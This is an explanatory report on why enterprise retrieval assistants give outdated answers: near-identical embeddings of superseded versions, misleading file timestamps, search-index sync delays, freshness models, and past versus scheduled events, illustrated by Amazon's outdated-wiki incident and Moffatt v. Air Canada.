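# Stale retrieved documents and time-sensitive errors in enterprise AI assistants

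## How retrieval assistants work and what makes a document stale

An enterprise AI assistant answers employees' questions using company material such as wikis, policies, emails, support tickets and calendars. Most such products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. This lets a company use a general-purpose model without training it on private files, and change the answers by changing the documents. But an answer is seldom more current than the passages it is based on. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how best to assemble RAG systems, describes corporate knowledge bases as a mixture of specifications, tickets, reports and meeting transcripts that change fast and sometimes contradict each other. Many of these documents were correct when written but no longer are,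 and companies usually don't remove them.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a company's travel policy of 1 January 2023 gives employees 30 days after a trip to submit their expenses. A revision that took effect on 1 July 2025 gives them 60. In December 2026 an employee asks the assistant how long they have to submit their travel expenses.

Before anyone asks a question, a program copies documents from the wiki, the shared drive and the mail server into a separate store, called the index, and returns at intervals to pick up changes. Searches run on these copies, not on the originals. The system also splits each copy into passages, or chunks, because a whole policy manual is too long and too varied to match against one question. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025), a study of documents that exist in many versions, used chunks of 512 tokens for its plain baseline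 system, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Splitting can do harm by separating a rule from its date. A policy tends to carry its effective date on the first page and its limits somewhere around section 4, so a chunk that states a 30-day limit may contain no date.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training has pulled the arrows of similar texts together and pushed those of dissimilar texts apart. When the employee's question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the search component compares the question's arrow *q* with the arrow *v* of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

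cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

The retrieval component scores each chunk by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's vector. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it reaches 1 when both point the same way. The component returns the few chunks with the highest scores. Software pastes them into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages, and the language model writes the reply. None of these steps uses dates unless someone has designed it to.

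### Why the 30-day and 60-day versions score alike

The two versions of the rule differ by a single digit, and the employee's question contains neither number. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses this amendment, from 30 days to 60, as an example and says that both versions lie almost equally close to the question. Xu does not measure this, but measurements exist elsewhere.

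*StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for the stored memories of AI agents, offers an explanation that is easy to write down. The embedding of each version consists roughly of a large part *s* for the shared subject (travel expenses, deadline) and a small part *a* for the value. With all arrows scaled to length one, the scores are

*q* · *v*₃₀ ≈ *q* · *s* + *q* · *a*₃₀
*q* · *v*₆₀ ≈ *q* · *s* + *q* · *a*₆₀

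The large term is the same in both lines, so the order of the two versions depends on *q* · (*a*₆₀ − *a*₃₀). Since the question is about the subject and mentions neither value, this difference is small and its sign is more or less random. If this explanation is right, the current version of a fact with *n* stored versions should come first with probability 1/*n*. On the benchmark's real data, similarity search put the current version first 46.4% of the time, close to the reciprocal of the average number of versions. Elsewhere the paper reports that a store keeping every version returned the current one among its first five results 98.5% of the time. Search therefore usually retrieves the current passage, but with an outdated one next to it or above it.

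*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that, surprisingly, a statement with a changed fact is on average closer to the original in embedding space than a paraphrase is. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 is a smaller edit than rewording the statement, and embedding distance tracks the size of the edit.

Putting the date or version into the question helps less than one would like. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.0 does not have that setting, but later versions do. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because every later page discusses the setting and so resembles the question more, whatever version number the question includes.

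Embeddings handle numbers poorly in general. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure (a 20% stake, a 5% stake). The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, like those in the travel policy, the average was 52.5%. The study excluded date comparisons as too complex. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on bare measurements and found somewhat better results, with about 68% of pairs in the right order. But in the two models it examined most closely, "2.5 seconds" was nearer to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds", apparently because the strings look more alike. The time expressions in that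 study were durations, so the result applies only by analogy to a phrase like "as of March 2024", though the PyTorch case is consistent with it.

It is harder to say how many wrong answers this causes. Depending on the language model, the plain system of Stuhlmann and colleagues correctly answered between 34% and 58% of 869 questions on software documentation, and between 21% and 26% of 547 questions on amended British statutes. These figures probably overstate the problem of similar versions, because the question sets also ask for lists of versions and for when something changed, and a search over single passages handles both poorly. Xu's test is smaller and artificial but closer to the travel policy. It uses 60 company rules, each in four versions with different numbers. For questions about the current value, similarity search ranked the right version first half the time and a superseded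 one first 35% of the time. The problem is not limited to embeddings, since Xu matched texts only by the words they share, and two versions of a rule share nearly all their words.

### Stale for which date?

The 30-day passage is a wrong answer for the employee in December 2026 but the right one for an auditor checking whether a colleague filed on time after a trip in October 2023. The two questions have different *reference dates*, the dates they are about. A statement also has a *validity interval*, the period during which it holds. The 30-day limit holds from 1 January 2023 to 30 June 2025, and the 60-day limit holds from 1 July 2025 until further notice. Databases have long had formal methods for handling such intervals. A document is *stale* when somebody uses it as evidence for a reference date outside the validity interval of the statement it contains.

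A document is stale when its information is out of date, regardless of when it was written. A 2014 rail travel rule that nobody has changed is still good evidence today. A message a colleague wrote last week, repeating the old 30-day limit from memory, was already stale evidence for the current limit when it was sent.

A document can also be too new for the question. Answering the auditor's question about October 2023 from the 60-day policy is an error of this kind, and so is answering a question about today from a policy that management has approved for next April. "Stale" is an awkward word for a rule that has not yet begun, but in both cases the document does not apply on the date in question. Xu's benchmark includes questions like the auditor's, about the value on some past date, and plain similarity search got 1.7% of them right. A search that ignores dates can be expected to do badly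 on these questions, but a random pick among four versions would get about 25% right. Something in the artificial texts must therefore have skewed the ranking, so the exact figure should not carry much weight.

Staleness applies to individual statements, and one page usually holds several. The limit in the 2023 policy has lapsed, but the address of the expenses office on the same page may still be correct. Discarding the whole page would lose the address.

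The end of a validity interval seldom appears in the document. Whoever wrote the 2023 policy could not have known that the limit would last until June 2025. An event elsewhere ended it, perhaps a new document or a decision that nobody put on the wiki. Readers therefore cannot confirm from the page alone that its contents still hold, even if they understand what its different timestamps mean.

### Where stale evidence comes from

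An assistant that answers "30 days" in December 2026 may have arrived there by quite different routes.

The page's owner may never have updated it. For example, Finance may have changed the limit to 60 days in the expenses software and announced it in a meeting, while the wiki still has the old number. The index has an accurate copy of the page and the search works as designed. Better retrieval can't fix the error because no document available to the assistant contains the 60-day limit. At most, the assistant could tell the employee how old its evidence is, or decline to answer.

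A retrieved document can also be stale because someone has corrected the source page but the index still holds the old copy. An employee who clicks on the citation then sees 60 days on the live page, next to an answer of 30. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in retrieval systems, lists this "stale indexing" as an operational failure separate from conflicting evidence. *RAGSmith* concludes for the same reason that retrieval over internal documents cannot rely purely on an index that is built once and never updated. The fix is to copy documents into the index more often, or whenever they change.

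In other cases the index holds both the old version and the new one, and they get nearly the same similarity scores. TechRadar's *What is Version Drift in AI?*, a commentary by the head of the document-management company AODocs, describes how such copies accumulate. Every "Save As", email attachment and download that syncs back to a shared drive creates a file that nobody will update again. AODocs sells a remedy, but these habits are common in offices. If the search returns only the superseded copy, the system will report outdated information as fact, as *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) observes of its own conflicting documents. If it returns both copies, the language model has to choose between them, and experiments on that choice have given mixed results.

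All the measurements of similarity search above concern this last situation, where the old and new documents are both in the collection. LayerRAG-Bench also builds its test collection this way, with 80 policies that each have a current and a superseded document. Researchers prefer this setup for a practical reason, which is that they can check an assistant's answer against the current document. They can't do this when nobody has corrected an outdated page, though that may well be the more common problem in a real company.

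The first step in telling these situations apart is to open the live page. If it has the 60-day limit, the index lagged. If it still has the 30-day limit, the next step is to look for another document with the new limit. If there is one, the old and new documents were stored side by side, or the new one has not reached the index yet. Finding none suggests that the page was neglected.

### Errors that resemble staleness

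The knowledge a language model gets from training also goes out of date. When asked about a government mileage rate, a model may give the old rate from its training data even though the retrieved passage has the new one. The error looks like one caused by a stale document, even though the document was current. Xu lists such conflicts between training and retrieved context as a failure separate from stale context. The risk is smaller for a private travel policy, since the policy was probably not in the model's training data.

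If the assistant answers "45 days" and no passage, old or new, contains that number, the model invented the answer rather than taking it from a stale document. Text that somebody planted to mislead the assistant is in the index, but unlike a stale document, it was false when it was added. LayerRAG-Bench covers only faults that arise without an attacker, including stale indexing. It does not claim to test prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read.

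Finally, documents can disagree for reasons unrelated to time. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) proposed a taxonomy of conflicts between retrieved sources, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses its definitions. A conflict is due to outdated information when the question has a verifiable answer and the sources differ because of changes over time. The taxonomy separates this from misinformation, differences of opinion, and complementary information, where several answers are correct because the question left something open. The travel policy could easily produce the last kind, with one page giving a 30-day deadline for staff in one country and another giving 60 days for staff in a second country, both in force today. An assistant that picked the newer page would give staff in the other country the wrong deadline.

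Asking whether a statement was ever true distinguishes most of these cases. A stale document's statement was once true, whereas an invented or planted one never was, except by luck. When two regional rules conflict, both are true at the same time, each in its own region.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon disputed reports that AI-written code had caused a run of failures on its retail website. It said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI-assisted tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

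On this description the case fits the definition. The wiki served as evidence, the reference date was the day the engineer acted, and "outdated" implies that the information was no longer true by then. Amazon did not disclose what the wiki contained, when it stopped being true, or whether a corrected page existed. Amazon's wording suggests a page that its owner never updated, but it could equally describe a lagging index copy or an old duplicate. The advice may also have gone beyond anything on the page, since Amazon said it was "inferred", and in that case some of the error lies in the model's reasoning. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let an engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Both explanations can be true, because a stale page can cause an error and weak controls can let it do more damage.

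Roytburg's Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) cites the Financial Times for four high-severity incidents in a single week, including a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the same account, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but the reference was deleted before the meeting that was to discuss it. The article's headline attributes the website's crashes to advice from an old wiki, but the text mentions the wiki only when quoting Amazon about a single incident, which it doesn't identify.

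There is no good reason to assume that the stale wiki page caused the six-hour disruption, which Amazon attributed to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports two separate outages, on 2 and 5 March, with about 120,000 and 6.3 million lost orders, and does not connect the wiki with either. How much damage the stale page did is therefore unknown. Amazon is also the only source for the page's role, and it had an interest in downplaying AI's part. Still, it had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing detail like the outdated wiki, so the incident is reasonable evidence that stale documents cause errors outside benchmarks.

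### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a weaker example of a stale-document error than its reputation suggests. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked at full fare, applied afterwards and did not get the discount. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

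Commentators disagree about what went wrong. The TechRadar article presents the case as a prominent example of an AI system relying on outdated policy information. The title of the law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* describes the same refund policy as one the chatbot "fabricated". Both cannot be right, because the information could be outdated only if Air Canada had once accepted claims after travel, and a policy the chatbot fabricated would never have been in force.

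The decision supports neither reading. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who wrote it, noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The record therefore does not show whether the chatbot used a language model, searched any documents, or returned replies that an employee had written years before. The decision also does not mention any earlier version of the bereavement policy. The closest evidence of a cause is a February 2023 email in which an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That update could have been meant to fix text that had gone out of date or text that was wrong from the start.

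The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether a company took reasonable care to make its statements accurate, so Rivers did not need to determine what caused the error. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

The choice of safeguard depends heavily on whether the 90-day rule in Moffatt had lapsed or never existed. A check on validity intervals could have caught a lapsed rule, but catching one that never existed would have required a check that each reply has a source. Moffatt would count as a case of staleness only if Air Canada had once accepted claims after travel, and the decision gives no date on which it did.

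## Document timestamps and delays in the search index

The revised travel policy took effect on 1 July 2025, but its file carries several other dates, each recording a different event. Search software usually uses only one or two of the dates in a file, and often not the ones that matter for the question.

### Six dates on one file

Suppose a finance manager drafted the revision in May 2025 and the file then had an ordinary life in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

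| Date | What happened | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written: 12 May 2025 | The manager finished the text | What could the author have known? |
| Published: 16 June 2025 | Finance posted the file for staff | Could an employee have read it by a given day? |
| Effective: 1 July 2025 | The 60-day limit began | Had the limit begun by the reference date? |
| Last reviewed: 12 January 2026 | The manager reread the policy and confirmed it | When did somebody last check that it was right? |
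| Last modified: 3 March 2026 | A colleague corrected a spelling mistake | Might the file differ from an earlier copy? |
| Ingested: 9 March 2026 | The weekly sync copied the corrected file into the index | Which version did the search use? |

On 20 June 2025, the 60-day policy was already the newest published document, but an employee who asked about the limit that day still needed the old answer, 30 days. Only the effective date shows that the new limit did not yet apply. None of the six dates shows whether the limit still applies in December 2026. The review date comes closest, since it records that a person thought the policy was correct eleven months earlier. But software cannot generate a review date by itself, so the date exists only if the company reviews its policies and has somewhere to record the result.

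A document's ingestion date may not show when the software last checked it for changes. In Bedrock, an AI service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each sync processes only documents added, changed or deleted since the last one, according to AWS's *Sync a data source*. Under such a scheme, the policy's ingestion date stays at 9 March 2026 even if the software checked the file again on 30 November and found it unchanged. An assistant therefore needs a seventh date, that of the last successful check, to say how current its copy is.

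### Timestamps that record the wrong event

The spelling correction does little harm, because it makes the current policy look newer. But people edit superseded files too. If a colleague fixes a broken link in the 2023 policy, which has the 30-day limit, in September 2026, that file will have the later modified date, and a search sorted by that date will put it first.

When a wiki moves to a new platform, every page can appear to have been created and modified on the day of the move unless the import tool keeps the original dates. An administrator can easily spot a large group of pages with the same date and treat their real dates as unknown.

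When a user copies a file, Windows gives the copy a new creation date but keeps the old modified date. A copy of the 2023 policy made this week therefore has a creation date three years later than its last edit. A creation date later than the modified date is a useful sign of a copy. Software that ranks by creation date alone will treat the copy as a new document.

Emails have accurate timestamps that are easy to misapply. A message sent on 3 December 2026 may consist of one new line ("see below") above a thread from 2024 that quotes the 30-day limit. The sending date applies only to the new line, and the rest of the text is two years older.

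Chunking can lose even a date that is stored separately from the text. In Classmethod's *The story about metadata being stored in an unexpected format* (2026), a developer describes storing a creation date in a small file alongside each document in Bedrock. Only some search results included the date. The developer used hierarchical chunking, in which the system matches small chunks against the question but also keeps the longer "parent" passage around each one. The stored metadata contained only the document's address and the text of the parent passage. The date was still recoverable in the developer's example because the document happened to include a "Created on" line near the top.

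### Finding a date in the text

When the metadata are missing or suspect, a program can look for dates in the document itself. Dates follow a limited number of patterns, so finding them is easier than converting them to calendar dates. "03/04/2025" is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, so the program needs to know where the author works. Relative expressions need an anchor, usually the date of writing. If an email of 12 June 2025 announces a new limit "from the first of next month", the limit starts on 1 July 2025. If somebody forwards the email on 3 December 2026 and the program uses the forwarding date as the anchor, it will calculate a start date of 1 January 2027 instead.

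The program must also identify what each date refers to. The travel policy might mention 1 January 2023, when the previous limit began, as well as 1 July 2025 and the end of a travel agency's contract on 31 December 2026. Choosing the latest date would return the contract's end date. A language model can often use the surrounding words to tell these dates apart, but it may also supply a plausible date where the text has none. Storing the original sentence next to the extracted date lets someone check the date.

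Other evidence can narrow down when an undated page was written. If the page mentions the company's move to a new office as a past event, someone wrote that sentence after the move. If the index first copied the page in February 2025, the text existed by then. These limits apply only to individual sentences, because someone may have added a line to a much older text. Statistical models can also estimate the period from vocabulary such as old product names, but these estimates will rarely distinguish two policies from neighbouring years.

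An index can date later edits to a page by comparing successive copies. If Monday's copy differs from the previous Monday's, the page changed during that week. But as *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) points out, a visit may reveal only whether the page has changed since the last visit. Two edits in the same week then look like one, and the system cannot tell a changed limit from a punctuation fix unless it also compares the texts.

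### Which dates search products use

Enterprise search products mostly rely on creation and modification dates, which software records automatically. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, gets content from outside systems through connectors, which copy it into Microsoft's index. An administrator matches each source's fields to a fixed set of labels. Microsoft provides labels for creation and last-modified dates, but not for effective or review dates. It ranks the last-modified label second only to the title for its potential effect on whether people find the content. A company can add an effective date as a custom property and make it available to search filters, but someone has to supply the values.

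Developers who build their own assistants on Microsoft 365 can fetch passages through its Copilot Retrieval API. Microsoft lists ten properties for filtering SharePoint and OneDrive files, and the only date among them is when the file was last modified. An example in Office 365 IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) restricts the search to Word documents last modified between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026. That search would miss the travel policy because the spelling correction in March changed its modification date, even though the 60-day limit was in force throughout those three months.

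A mistyped filter can be worse, because the service ignores it and searches everything. The same interface returns no metadata by default, according to Microsoft. Unless the developer requests dates, as the Office 365 IT Pros example does, the language model can judge a passage's age only from its wording. These defaults are for outside developers, and Microsoft's own Copilot may handle dates differently. Copilot's documentation is inconsistent about what users can ask for. In 2024, Microsoft gave the example of requesting all files modified in the last week, which works if the administrator has applied the right label, but on another page Microsoft says that prompts can use only the title label.

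Amazon's products also rely on file dates. Amazon Q Business can favour recent documents, but AWS's *Tuning the query results based on document attribute relevancy* lists only the creation date and the last update as measures of recency. (AWS closed the product to new customers on 31 July 2026 and recommends Amazon Quick instead, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change*.) Administrators of Amazon Quick can limit which Google Drive files it copies by last-modified date, with a start date that defaults to one year back. Using this filter with the default start date would leave out the 2014 rail travel rule, which still applies but which nobody has changed, and no later ranking or reasoning could recover it.

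AWS's *Connect a SharePoint data source* describes a Bedrock option to extract up to 30 SharePoint columns as metadata for filtering, and one of these could be an effective date. The administrator must enter each column's name exactly, including capitals. Google's Agentspace also appears to let developers choose which date to use. An example on Google's developer forum, *How to prioritize fresh knowledge for GoogleCloud Agentspace Knowledge assistants?*, ranks recent items higher using a date field that the developer names. So the software can often use a better date than the modified one, but only if the company has recorded it.

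### How long a change takes to reach the index

Until September 2026, customers of Bedrock's managed knowledge bases had to start each sync by hand or build their own scheduler. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) announces daily, weekly and monthly schedules, and suggests a weekly one for policy documents in SharePoint. The default is still no schedule, so the index doesn't change unless the company sets one up or starts a sync itself.

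Amazon Quick syncs daily by default. A single sync can run for up to 14 days before the system stops it, according to AWS's *Knowledge bases*, so copies of documents in a very large collection may be more than a day old even on a daily schedule. Microsoft's connectors offer intervals from 15 minutes to four weeks. The shorter intervals are practical because an incremental crawl, unlike a full crawl, processes only new and modified items.

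Microsoft explains that incremental crawls do not handle deletions, so a policy that Finance has removed from the source stays in the index until the next full crawl. Full crawls run about once a day by default for most connectors, according to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), but an administrator can choose a longer interval. Amazon Quick can also keep deleted documents in its index. If a sync would delete more than a set percentage of the documents, the system skips the deletions, because a network fault or a change in permissions can make files seem to disappear. This safeguard applies to deliberate deletions too, so a company that removes several hundred old policies in one afternoon may find that its assistant still cites them.

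A search index may also process new documents and edits at different speeds. In June 2024, a participant in *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, quoted documentation that said Copilot's index added new SharePoint documents daily but immediately updated those already indexed. If this is still true, a company that publishes its 60-day limit as a new file may have to wait up to a day before Copilot can find it, and until then Copilot will have only the old file. Editing the existing file would avoid this delay.

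Frequent checking is wasteful because most visits find nothing new. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* cites an estimate that up to 53% of the major search engines' crawling traffic goes to unchanged pages. Many sources can instead notify the index when something changes, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. The workplace search company Glean says in *Connector refresh rates* that it must still fetch the content and update the index after a notification. Its connectors can also run scheduled crawls to catch changes that the notifications missed.

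### Freshness and age of a copy

*Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, defines two measures of the effect of these delays. They were developed for web search engines but apply equally well to a company's index. The *freshness* of a copy is 1 while it matches the original and 0 while it does not. The freshness of a collection is the average over its documents, so an index of 1,000 pages with 900 accurate copies has a freshness of 0.9. The *age* of a copy is 0 while it matches the original, and otherwise the time since the original changed. Age does not depend on when the document was written, so an exact copy of a policy from 2014 has age 0.

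To predict freshness one needs a model of how documents change. The simplest is a Poisson process, in which changes come at random moments, independently of each other, at an average rate of *r* per day. The probability that a document has not changed in the *t* days since the last sync is then e^(−*rt*), and this is also the copy's expected freshness at that moment. Averaging over a sync interval of *I* days gives

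expected freshness = (1/*I*) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−*rI*)) / (*rI*)

For a page that changes once every 30 days on average, *r* is 1/30. With weekly syncing, *rI* is 7/30, or about 0.233, and the expected freshness is (1 − 0.792)/0.233, or about 0.89. A similar integral gives the average age.

| Sync interval | Expected freshness | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 8 minutes |
| 7 days | 0.89 | 6 hours |
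| 30 days | 0.63 | 4 days |

With monthly syncing, the copy of a page that changes once a month on average is wrong more than a third of the time. The page may not change at all in some months and may change twice in others, and every change has to wait for the next sync. The average ages look small because accurate copies count as zero. Among out-of-date copies, the average age under monthly syncing is about 11 days.

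Policies usually change much less often. The 30-day travel limit lasted 912 days, and at that rate weekly syncing gives a freshness of 0.996. This overstates how well the index serves employees, because the formula averages over time rather than over questions. If Finance edits a page on a Tuesday and the connector runs on Mondays, the index has the old text for six days, and those may well be the days when most people ask about the change.

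The same analysis casts some doubt on AWS's advice to match the sync frequency to how often the content changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that, for a fixed total number of syncs, syncing pages in proportion to how often they change gives lower average freshness than syncing them all equally often. In their example, one page changes nine times a day and another changes once. Syncing the fast page once gains only about 40 minutes of accuracy on average, because the page soon changes again, while syncing the slow page once gains six hours. In a second example, with five pages that change one to five times a day and five syncs to divide among them, the best plan never syncs the page that changes most often.

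That conclusion depends on the measure. If the aim is a low average age, pages that change often should get slightly more visits than pages that change slowly. It also depends on the budget, since a company that can easily sync its whole collection overnight doesn't need to choose. But when the budget is tight, it would make little sense to use most of it on a support page that somebody edits every hour while policies are synced only once a month.

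Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the random-change model by visiting about 720,000 web pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. Daily visits could not show how often the fastest pages changed, and four months was too short for pages that rarely change, such as most company policies. They also acknowledged that pages updated on a regular schedule may not fit the model. Policies often change at the start of a quarter or financial year, and a company that knows the date can run a sync that night.

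The more serious limit is that freshness compares the copy only with its source. Cho and Garcia-Molina call the source "the real-world database", which is reasonable for a search engine whose task is to reproduce the web. But if Finance never updated a wiki page, a perfectly synchronised copy has freshness 1 and age 0, and the assistant still tells the employee 30 days. If the outdated wiki in Amazon's incident was a page of this kind, hourly syncing would not have helped. Microsoft's federated connectors, which are in early preview, would not have helped either, although they remove the sync delay by fetching the live page when a question is asked.

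## Telling scheduled, current and past events apart

An assistant can mislead an employee about an event even when its index matches its sources exactly, because people write most about events before they happen. A system migration may produce an announcement, a calendar invitation and several reminders, then nothing once it is over. If an employee asks about the migration afterwards, the assistant has mostly documents that describe it as still to come.

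### Three times and five statuses

Suppose a payroll manager writes in a memo of 12 May 2026 that the payroll system will move to a new provider on 1 June. On 10 June an employee asks the assistant whether it has moved. The writing time (12 May), the event time (1 June) and the question time (10 June) all matter. The employee is asking about the present, so the question time is also the reference date.

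The *event status* is the event's state on the reference date: scheduled, under way, completed, postponed or cancelled. A postponed event may not have a new date yet. "Unknown" is not an event status because it describes the assistant's evidence. The payroll move has a definite status on 10 June even if no document shows what it is.

Office software only partly records an event's status. The iCalendar standard, which calendar programs use to exchange entries, lets an organiser mark an event as tentative, confirmed or cancelled, but it has a "completed" value only for tasks. A confirmed meeting from last week therefore looks the same in the calendar whether or not anyone attended.

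### From "will move" to "has moved"

The tempting inference goes like this:

1. On 12 May the payroll manager wrote that the system would move on 1 June.
2. Today is 10 June.
3. Therefore the system has moved.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first premise is about a plan and the conclusion is about an event. The missing premise is that nobody changed the date after 12 May, that the team attempted the move on 1 June, and that the attempt had succeeded by 10 June. The memo shows only that somebody intended the move.

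Once a scheduled date has passed, it is safer to infer that a rule has taken effect than that a migration has happened. The 60-day travel limit began on 1 July 2025 without anyone having to act that day, because Finance had set the date and nobody withdrew it. A migration also needs engineers, a working data transfer and a provider who is ready.

One could reply that most plans go ahead, and that somebody would have announced a delay. How much the lack of an announcement proves depends on what people in the company usually announce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of migrations happen on time, that teams announce 80% of the completed ones, and that they announce 60% of the delays. The assistant finds the original memo and no follow-up. Then

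P(moved | no follow-up) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The silence lowers the probability from 80% to 67%. In a company where teams announce 60% of delays but never announce successes, the same silence would raise it from 80% to 91%. An assistant rarely knows which kind of company it is in. It also can't be sure that there was no follow-up, since the index may not have copied one yet.

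### Four plans on 10 June

Suppose a product launch is planned for 1 June, and on 28 May the product manager writes in a chat channel, "We're pushing this back three weeks." The launch is now on 22 June, but the message doesn't mention either date, the product or the word "launch". A search for the launch will easily find the original announcement but may well miss the message that overrides it. If it does, the assistant reports a launch that has not happened. Revised deadlines in workplace records cause the same problem.

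When organisers cancel a meeting, they tend to delete the calendar entry but leave the agenda on the wiki and the invitation in everyone's mailbox. An assistant that searches only the wiki and the mail could report that the meeting took place on 1 June, and even present the agenda items as the topics people discussed. Minutes would be much better evidence of a meeting than an agenda, because people normally write them during or after it.

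A merger involves several events. The companies sign an agreement, regulators approve it, and the companies then close the deal. If the press release gives an expected closing date of 1 June "subject to regulatory approval", the date depends on a decision that neither company controls. An assistant that omits those four words from a summary presents a conditional plan as a firm one. Evidence of approval would not show that the merger is complete either, because closing is a separate step. On 10 June, the correct answer may be that the companies have signed the agreement but the merger is still pending.

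Each occurrence of a recurring event has its own status. If a security review falls on the first Monday of every month, then on 10 June 2026 the date of the June review, 1 June, has passed, and the July review is scheduled for 6 July. The rule "first Monday" generates both dates but doesn't show whether the June review took place. Calendar programs store a skipped or moved occurrence as an exception to the rule, so an index that copies only the rule will still list the review on its original date.

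### Notices that still read "upcoming"

The reverse error is to present a finished event as pending. For example, a wiki page from May mentions "the upcoming all-hands meeting on 1 June". When an employee asks on 10 June when the next all-hands is, the assistant copies the tense along with the date and answers, "The all-hands is coming up on 1 June."

Describing a past event as upcoming is easier to catch than claiming that a scheduled event took place. If today is 10 June, comparing the dates shows that an all-hands cannot still be coming up on 1 June, but not that it took place. A rule that changes "will" to "did" whenever the date has passed would therefore replace the first error with the second. "The all-hands was scheduled for 1 June" is correct whether or not the meeting took place.

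An undated notice is harder to classify because it gives no event time to compare with today's date. A page might contain the sentence "The upcoming migration will affect expense claims." The assistant can tell only that the migration was still to come when somebody wrote the sentence, which may have been last week or three years ago.

### "Next Friday" and "currently"

A relative date can be ambiguous even to a reader who knows when it was written. If the payroll manager writes on Wednesday 3 June that the system will move "next Friday", some readers will understand 5 June and others 12 June. An assistant that counts from the day of the question, Wednesday 10 June, will get 12 June or 19 June. It may give the right date by luck, which makes the mistake of counting from the wrong day hard to notice in testing.

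Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In *Online Appendix to An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution*, Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues list the rules of a program that interpreted Spanish conversations about scheduling meetings. Each rule has a certainty factor. Counting "tomorrow" from the date of the conversation gets 0.9. Counting "next Monday" from that date gets only 0.2, because the speaker may be counting from another date that has come up. Counting it from a date mentioned earlier gets 0.3, minus a deduction for how far back the mention was. In one example, a speaker suggests "next Monday" on Monday 23 September, and the program resolves this to 30 September. The reply, "Tuesday is better for me", refers to 1 October, even though the next day is also a Tuesday.

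The same is true of email threads. A reply such as "Tuesday is better" has a precise sending date, but an assistant should not count from that date to work out which Tuesday the sender means.

TimeML, a standard for marking up events and times in text, stores each time expression with the calendar date it refers to and a pointer to the time used to calculate that date, often the document's creation date. "Currently" gets a special value for the present and a pointer to the time that counts as present. Without the pointer, an assistant is likely to read "the payroll team currently uses the old provider" as a statement about the day of the question. Rewriting the sentence as "As of 12 May 2026, the payroll team uses the old provider" when the page is indexed would prevent this, provided that somebody wrote the original sentence on 12 May. Even then, the assistant could not tell from the sentence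 how long the arrangement lasted.

TimeML also marks the tense of each event and whether the text negates it. It treats "postpone" and "cancel" as separate events, linked to the event they act on. A program that uses this markup can tell that "the team cancelled the move" mentions a move but does not describe one taking place. Related research on event factuality grades how firmly a source commits to an event. In FactBank, a collection by Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), the grades are certain, probable and possible, and each can apply to an event that the source asserts or denies. These grades separate "the system will move" from "the system might move". However, they record the writer's commitment on 12 May, so they do not depend on what happened on 1 June.

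### Rules in recent agent systems

*TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds timelines from collections of documents, mostly news. The system calculates dates from each document's creation date, then checks separately whether the text negates an event, how certain the event is, and whether it depends on a condition. When the timeline is about a particular person or organisation, the system counts future events stated with "will" as facts and leaves out conditional ones. The payroll move would therefore go on the timeline from the day of the memo, but a merger that will close "if regulators approve" would not. This may suit a news timeline, but an office assistant would need to keep the label "planned" on the payroll entry.

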